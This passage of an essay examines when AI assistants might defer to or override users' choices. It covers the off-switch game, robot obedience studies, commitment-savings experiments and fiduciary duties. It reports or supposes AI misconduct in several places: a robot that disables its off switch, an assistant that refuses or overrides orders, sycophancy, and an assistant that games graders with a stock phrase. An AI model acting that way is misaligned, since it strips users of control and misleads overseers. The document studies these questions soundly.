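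These documents set a standard in words. Unlike the models of Evans and colleagues or Skalse and Abate, they don't assign each user a reward function, a discount rate or a level of noise. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, for example, and a developer can apply that rule to the woman who missed the dinner without inferring how much she values her sister's friendship. The rule is a normative assumption that developers couldn't infer from behaviour alone, and writing it down lets other people criticise it.

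But a written rule doesn't specify how much it should count when it conflicts with another aim, such as being supportive. A human rater or another language model has to decide whether a particular answer is flattery or deserved encouragement. A reward model trained on those decisions will also learn the mistakes in them.

Having a rule against sycophancy also doesn't show that an assistant follows it. OpenAI had such a rule when it released the GPT-4o update, partly because none of the tests it required before a release measured whether the model followed the rule. It has since said that stated goals "need to be backed by strong evals" and that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Anthropic's current constitution is newer than the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study, so the study's figures don't show how well the constitution works.

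The study does show how researchers can measure autonomy and reliance. Its scale for value judgments runs from conversations in which the assistant helps someone clarify her own values to those in which she systematically leaves moral judgments to it. The scale for reliance runs from using the assistant as one tool among many to being unable to get through the day without it. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, since someone who navigates by GPS and can no longer steer by the stars may be just as able to go where she wants.

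By this standard, the frank answer about the sister may not be ideal either. It leads to the better result, but it tells the woman what to do. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that replaces people's value judgments with its own can disempower them, even if its advice is well meant. They might prefer an answer that asked what she wanted from the relationship and how she thought her sister felt. That would leave the decision with her, but she might still decide to say nothing.

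This difference is hard to measure. The researchers found that their grader sometimes classified the same advice differently when the assistant added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained with that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

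## When an assistant should defer to a choice it thinks mistaken

A chat assistant can only advise the woman who missed her sister's dinner. An assistant that shops, books and pays for her can also act on its own view of what is best for her, so it has to decide when to let her stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow the plan or switch the robot off. As in CIRL, the robot tries to maximise the human's reward without fully knowing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that the model covers any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person, so the off switch could be a button marked "no".

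Suppose a smoker has said she would like to quit, and her assistant is considering removing cigarettes from her weekly order. The assistant estimates a 60 per cent chance that removing them is worth +1 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −1 because she is content to smoke and was only being polite. Leaving the order alone is worth 0. If the assistant removes the cigarettes without asking, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks first and she judges perfectly, she accepts the change when it is good for her and vetoes it otherwise, so the expected value is 0.6.

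Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human judges perfectly, proposing a plan the human can veto is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could help or harm the human. A robot that is certain of the plan's value learns nothing from a veto, so it does worse by waiting if the human might make a mistake.

### How the kind of mistake changes the answer

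If the smoker errs at random with probability e, the value of proposing the change is:

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Proposing is better than acting alone when e, her chance of a mistake, is below 0.4. More generally, when the stakes are ±1, proposing is better if her chance of a mistake is lower than the assistant's chance of being wrong. An assistant that was 90 per cent sure would gain by proposing only if she erred less than 10 per cent of the time.

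People's mistakes may also lean one way. A smoker who is embarrassed to turn down healthy suggestions might accept changes that she doesn't want. Another might want to quit but refuse a helpful change because she has a craving when the assistant asks. The results are:

| Her mistakes | Value of proposing | Value if the rate is 50% | When proposing beats acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at rate e | 0.6 − e | 0.1 | e is below 0.4 |
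| Accepts bad changes, at rate a | 0.6 − 0.4a | 0.4 | Always, unless a is 1, when they are equal |
| Refuses good changes, at rate r | 0.6 × (1 − r) | 0.3 | r is below two-thirds |

The assistant would have made the change if it hadn't asked the user, so her answer affects the outcome only if she vetoes the change. She gains 1 by vetoing a bad change and loses 1 by vetoing a good one. Accepting a bad change leaves her no worse off than if the assistant had never asked.

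The opposite holds when the assistant would otherwise do nothing, because then the harm comes from her approving a bad order. Suppose the woman asks for cigarettes, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the order would be worth −1 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth +1. If she always approves a good order and a craving makes her approve a bad one with probability a, deferring is worth 0.4 − 0.6a, which is better than ordering nothing only if a is below two-thirds.

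Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse Boltzmann errors, which are less likely when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from proposing the plan is:

gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

A robot has most reason to defer when it is unsure whether its plan is good and the human's decisions closely follow her interests. Responsiveness measures how closely they do: it is how much her chance of approving the plan rises, on average, as the plan gets better. The robot must weigh the benefit of deferring against what it would lose if her corrections, meaning decisions that go against its best guess, were unrelated to how good the plan is.

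Their example at the other extreme is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it already has the right destination and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that a robot dealing with an imperfect human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

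A designer could make an assistant defer more often by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and strengthening its incentive to defer caused a greater loss when it had more actions to choose from. Their model covers only one decision, in which the human's veto is the only source of information about her reward. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

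### Obedience and wrong models

In the off-switch game, an assistant that asks for permission has to accept the answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order and then decides whether to follow it.

Suppose the smoker refuses to let her assistant remove the cigarettes. If cravings make her refuse half of all good changes, her refusal raises the probability that removing the cigarettes would be bad for her from 40 to 57 per cent, so the assistant should defer to her. If cravings make her refuse 80 per cent of good changes, the probability rises only to 45 per cent, and an assistant that simply maximised expected value would remove the cigarettes anyway.

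Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct. If she sometimes errs at random, the learning robot does better, and eventually it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

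These results reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a shopping assistant describes food only by its price and healthiness, and assumes that people prefer cheap and healthy food. A mother orders a loaf that is more expensive and less healthy than another because it is the only bread her son will eat. Her loaf scores worse however the assistant weighs price against health, so the assistant confidently replaces it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

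They also propose a way to notice the problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it can find preferences that would make each order, taken alone, the best choice. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The mother's loaf would fail this check.

A wrong model of temptation is harder to detect. Suppose the smoker's assistant believes that cravings make her refuse 80 per cent of good changes, so it acts without asking and gets an expected value of 0.2. If the true figure is 20 per cent, asking would have been worth 0.48. The opposite mistake would lose less here, since an assistant that wrongly trusted her answers would get 0.12 instead of 0.2. Asking would also help to correct the model, because the assistant would see how often she vetoes its proposals, which it can't learn if it never asks. If its 60 per cent estimate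 is right, she should veto 88 per cent of them if she refuses 80 per cent of good changes, but only 52 per cent if she refuses 20 per cent.

Deferring could be the worse mistake if the assistant were rightly 90 per cent sure that the change would help. But its confidence may come from the same faulty model that leads it to distrust her. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now. That advice seems sensible, although the people in their simulations made only random errors. A craving that recurs every evening would mislead a robot that expected errors to average out.

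### Between asking and refusing

An assistant that thinks a choice mistaken can respond more or less forcefully:

| Response | What the smoker's assistant might do | When it could help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tell her that her insurance covers nicotine patches | She lacks a fact | Nagging someone who already knows |
| Ask | Ask whether she still wants to quit | The assistant is unsure of her goal | Her answer may depend on when it asks |
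| Delay | Accept the order but deliver tomorrow | The craving will pass | Some needs can't wait |
| Add friction | Make her search for cigarettes each time | She is acting on impulse | It burdens people who don't regret smoking |
| Enforce a commitment | Follow her earlier instruction not to buy any | She foresaw the temptation | She may have changed her mind |
| Refuse | Never order cigarettes | The harm is grave and the assistant's evidence is strong | It overrides her completely if the assistant is wrong |

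An assistant can use delay or added effort to distinguish a tempted smoker from a contented one. Suppose a cigarette gives the tempted smoker 10 units of pleasure at once and 15 units of harm later, and she halves the value of anything in the future. A cigarette now is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 to her, so she smokes. A cigarette tomorrow is worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, so she won't order any if the assistant only ever delivers the next day. She also won't smoke if getting a cigarette now takes immediate effort that she counts as 3 units of harm, since 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

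A contented smoker who rates the later harm at 8 would still order cigarettes with either friction or a delay. But friction adds 3 units of effort to every order, whereas a delay only requires her to plan a day ahead. Neither will help the tempted smoker much if a shop downstairs sells cigarettes.

Enforcing a commitment is harder to justify if the woman says she has changed her mind. The assistant could let her cancel at any time, with a day's delay before the cancellation takes effect. A craving would probably pass in that time, but a settled decision to keep smoking would not. If she had made the commitment during a brief panic about her health, she would be free of it a day after cancelling.

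### Evidence from people who bind themselves

The Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, tested savings accounts that customers could not draw on until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, report that the bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients and 202 of them, or 28 per cent, opened one. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction brought no financial reward.

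After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, an increase of about 81 per cent on earlier balances. Results varied widely, and half of the accounts never received a second deposit. The bank also visited a comparison group to encourage saving without offering the new account. The average difference between the two visited groups was not statistically significant, but clients in the group assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. The restriction therefore seems to have helped some people more than encouragement alone would have.

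Customers may have opened the accounts for various reasons. Women whose survey answers showed a preference reversal were 16 percentage points more likely to accept the offer, which suggests that some of them were guarding against temptation. Ashraf and colleagues also consider whether women used the accounts to keep money from husbands or relatives. The contracts made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moving away, though nobody used one in the first six months. An assistant that enforces commitments would need exceptions too, because people can't foresee every reason they might have to break a promise to themselves.

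The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*). Customers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11 per cent) signed. By the end of the contract, those who signed had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

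The bank tested people again at twelve months, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated missing tests. This effect is sizeable because only about 9 to 15 per cent of the control group had quit. However, 66 per cent of the people who signed had failed to quit and lost their deposits.

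The contracts alone probably can't explain the whole effect. In the largest wave of the experiment, 11.5 per cent of those offered a contract passed the later test, compared with 8.5 per cent of the control group, if everyone who missed the test counts as a smoker. Only one in ten of those offered a contract signed it, so the contracts would have had to raise the signers' pass rate by about 32 points to produce that gap alone, but only 18 per cent of signers passed. Chance may account for some of the gap, and Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract could have encouraged others to quit. Karlan and Zinman disclose ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

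John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found a similar split in another experiment, where people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of those who took up the plan defaulted. They lost one to two days' wages, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, which also reports similar failure rates in many other commitment studies.

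John suggests that people may have chosen penalties too small to change their behavior. In the gym example, a penalty of 2 was enough to make the woman exercise. With a penalty of 0.5, she would still prefer to go home when she was at the door, because she would value going home at −0.5 and exercising at −1. She would then lose the penalty as well as the membership fee. A fully sophisticated person would reject such a weak commitment, but someone who underestimates her temptation may accept it.

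An assistant that sells or suggests commitments should look at how many people they leave worse off, as well as at their average effect. It could begin with a small trial and ask a user to predict how often she will keep to it. If she predicts nine days in ten but keeps to it on only four, she has evidence that she overestimates her follow-through before she risks much money.

### Assistants that support self-control

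Many apps let people block or limit their own use of other apps. *SwitchTube* (2026) reports that stronger enforcement or friction generally reduces screen time more. But less screen time doesn't show that people are better off, because a blocker also reduces screen time when it stops someone from doing what she needs to do.

For *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) interviewed eleven computer users, who preferred notifications they could dismiss. One student described having to disable a blocker to study English on YouTube and then getting distracted. The researchers then built an assistant that asks what the user intends to do, follows up with at most two clarifying questions, and monitors the screen. A language model checks whether the activity fits the stated intention, so the same website can count as work for one person and a distraction for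 another. If the user strays, she gets a reminder that she can ignore or correct.

They tested it for three weeks with 22 people, who also used a simple reminder and a version that only recorded activity. By a language model's estimate, participants were off task 10.4 per cent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 per cent with the simple reminder. They also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44) than with the reminder (4.23). The trial was small, and some participants found the notifications a burden, but it shows that a fairly mild intervention can help people do what they said they would, at least for a few weeks. It does not address whether the accountant should have stayed on task for another evening.

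Helping a person choose a goal can also affect how much they care about it. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared an AI career coach with a written questionnaire and with no support, and attributed the coach's benefit to people feeling accountable. But *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that people who used more elaborate chatbots were less committed to their goals and had less intention to act. It recommended letting users find a goal that matters to them before working out the steps, and letting them change the plan.

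### The case for and against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. Holding the smoker to an instruction she gave on Sunday is a mild form, because she requested it. Refusing to order cigarettes for a woman who has never wanted to quit is a much stronger form.

One argument for intervening is that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. It has to show products in some order, and the order can affect what they choose, just as Joe took whichever food was at the front of the cafeteria. Putting the fruit there still leaves him free to take the cake. Other companies may also be trying hard to exploit people's impulses, so an assistant that never intervenes may leave people unprotected.

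Preventing a serious and irreversible mistake can justify interrupting someone who probably isn't making one. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a man's bank transfer is a slip that would lose him £1,000. Holding the payment until he confirms it would save him £20 on average, assuming he would then notice the slip, while he might pay only £1 to avoid the bother. Refusing the payment would prevent the same loss, but 98 per cent of the time it would block a payment he meant to make. If each of those blocked payments cost him £50, refusing would cost him £49 on average, more than the £20 it saves. The 2 per cent chance of a slip therefore justifies a short delay but not a refusal.

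*SIGMA* (2026) argues that an assistant should point out risks a person may not have considered, then respect her decision rather than intervene more strongly. Its reasons are that she has to live with the consequences, and that assuming she can't handle help is disrespectful and usually mistaken. The second concern is greater for a widely used assistant, because the same misjudgment that leads a friend to annoy one smoker could lead the assistant to override the decisions of millions of people.

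Overruling people can also make them less honest. If an assistant takes away a smoker's cigarettes whenever she says she wishes she could stop, she has a good reason not to say it. The assistant then loses some of its best evidence about what she wants, and she misses a chance to talk about quitting.

These are strong reasons against overriding a clear and settled choice. They are less decisive when a person's choices conflict, because an assistant told to respect her decision still has to choose between Sunday's instruction and Monday's order. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define a person's flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates. The smoker herself seems best placed to make that judgment about her own smoking. She could decide in advance how firmly the assistant should resist her and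 how she can overrule it.

Some people invite an assistant to make their decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which Claude told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, substance use, dating and other personal matters. The users repeatedly asked it whether their choices were acceptable and adopted its judgments as their own.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tries to measure whether assistants leave important decisions to users. It deducts eight points for making the decision or pushing hard for one option, four for subtle steering, and two for failing to say that the decision is the user's. An assistant could avoid the last deduction with a stock phrase, which could also satisfy Sharma and colleagues' grader.

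### A duty of loyalty and care

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have long had to use their own judgment on behalf of people who know less than they do. The law often treats them as fiduciaries, who must act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a procedure for building AI systems that uphold such duties when the companies running the systems owe them to users.

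They argue for these duties on the grounds that clients are vulnerable because they entrust power to an expert, and that no contract can specify everything the expert should do. Both reasons apply to an assistant with access to someone's money and messages. A user's consent isn't enough to protect her, because few people read the terms, and a system that optimises for clicks can learn to get consent from people who don't understand what they are agreeing to.

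Benthall and Shekman distinguish two interpretations of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the client's directions, while the best-interests model gives it more discretion to do what is good for her. Their example of the best-interests model is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. This serves her interests and barely reduces her control, because the messages still disappear if she does nothing.

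Under this procedure, designers identify the setting and the people the system serves, assess those people's interests, combine them where they conflict, and check the system for loyalty and care. An explicit question is whether the assessment discounts future rewards, and by how much. Because behaviour may be a poor guide to interests, designers can also use legal standards of what a reasonable person in a given role would want, such as the rule of prudent investment that trustees must follow.

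This standard works better for pensions than for smoking. People who entrust their savings to a fund mostly want similar things, but assuming that smokers want to quit would be wrong for nearly a third of those in the American survey. Benthall and Shekman reduce the difficulty by considering a person's interests only in a particular role, such as patient or investor. But a general assistant handles a person's shopping, work and friendships, so no single role limits what counts as that person's interest.

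The duty of loyalty gives clearer guidance about conflicts of interest involving the assistant's maker. If a tobacco company pays the maker to show its products first, the assistant has a conflict of interest whether or not the smoker wants to quit. Extending fiduciary duties to platforms is controversial partly because many of them also serve advertisers, and the law remains unsettled. The European Union's Data Governance Act already requires companies that manage people's data on their behalf to act in those people's best interests.

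A fiduciary can be loyal to a client without overruling the client's choices. Benthall and Shekman list informed consent among the duties in health care, so a doctor who thinks a patient should stop smoking can recommend treatment but needs the patient's agreement to provide it. Courts can also examine a fiduciary's conduct afterwards, so a company whose assistant delayed or refused an order might have to show what the customer had asked for, what the assistant knew, and whether the company profited from the decision.
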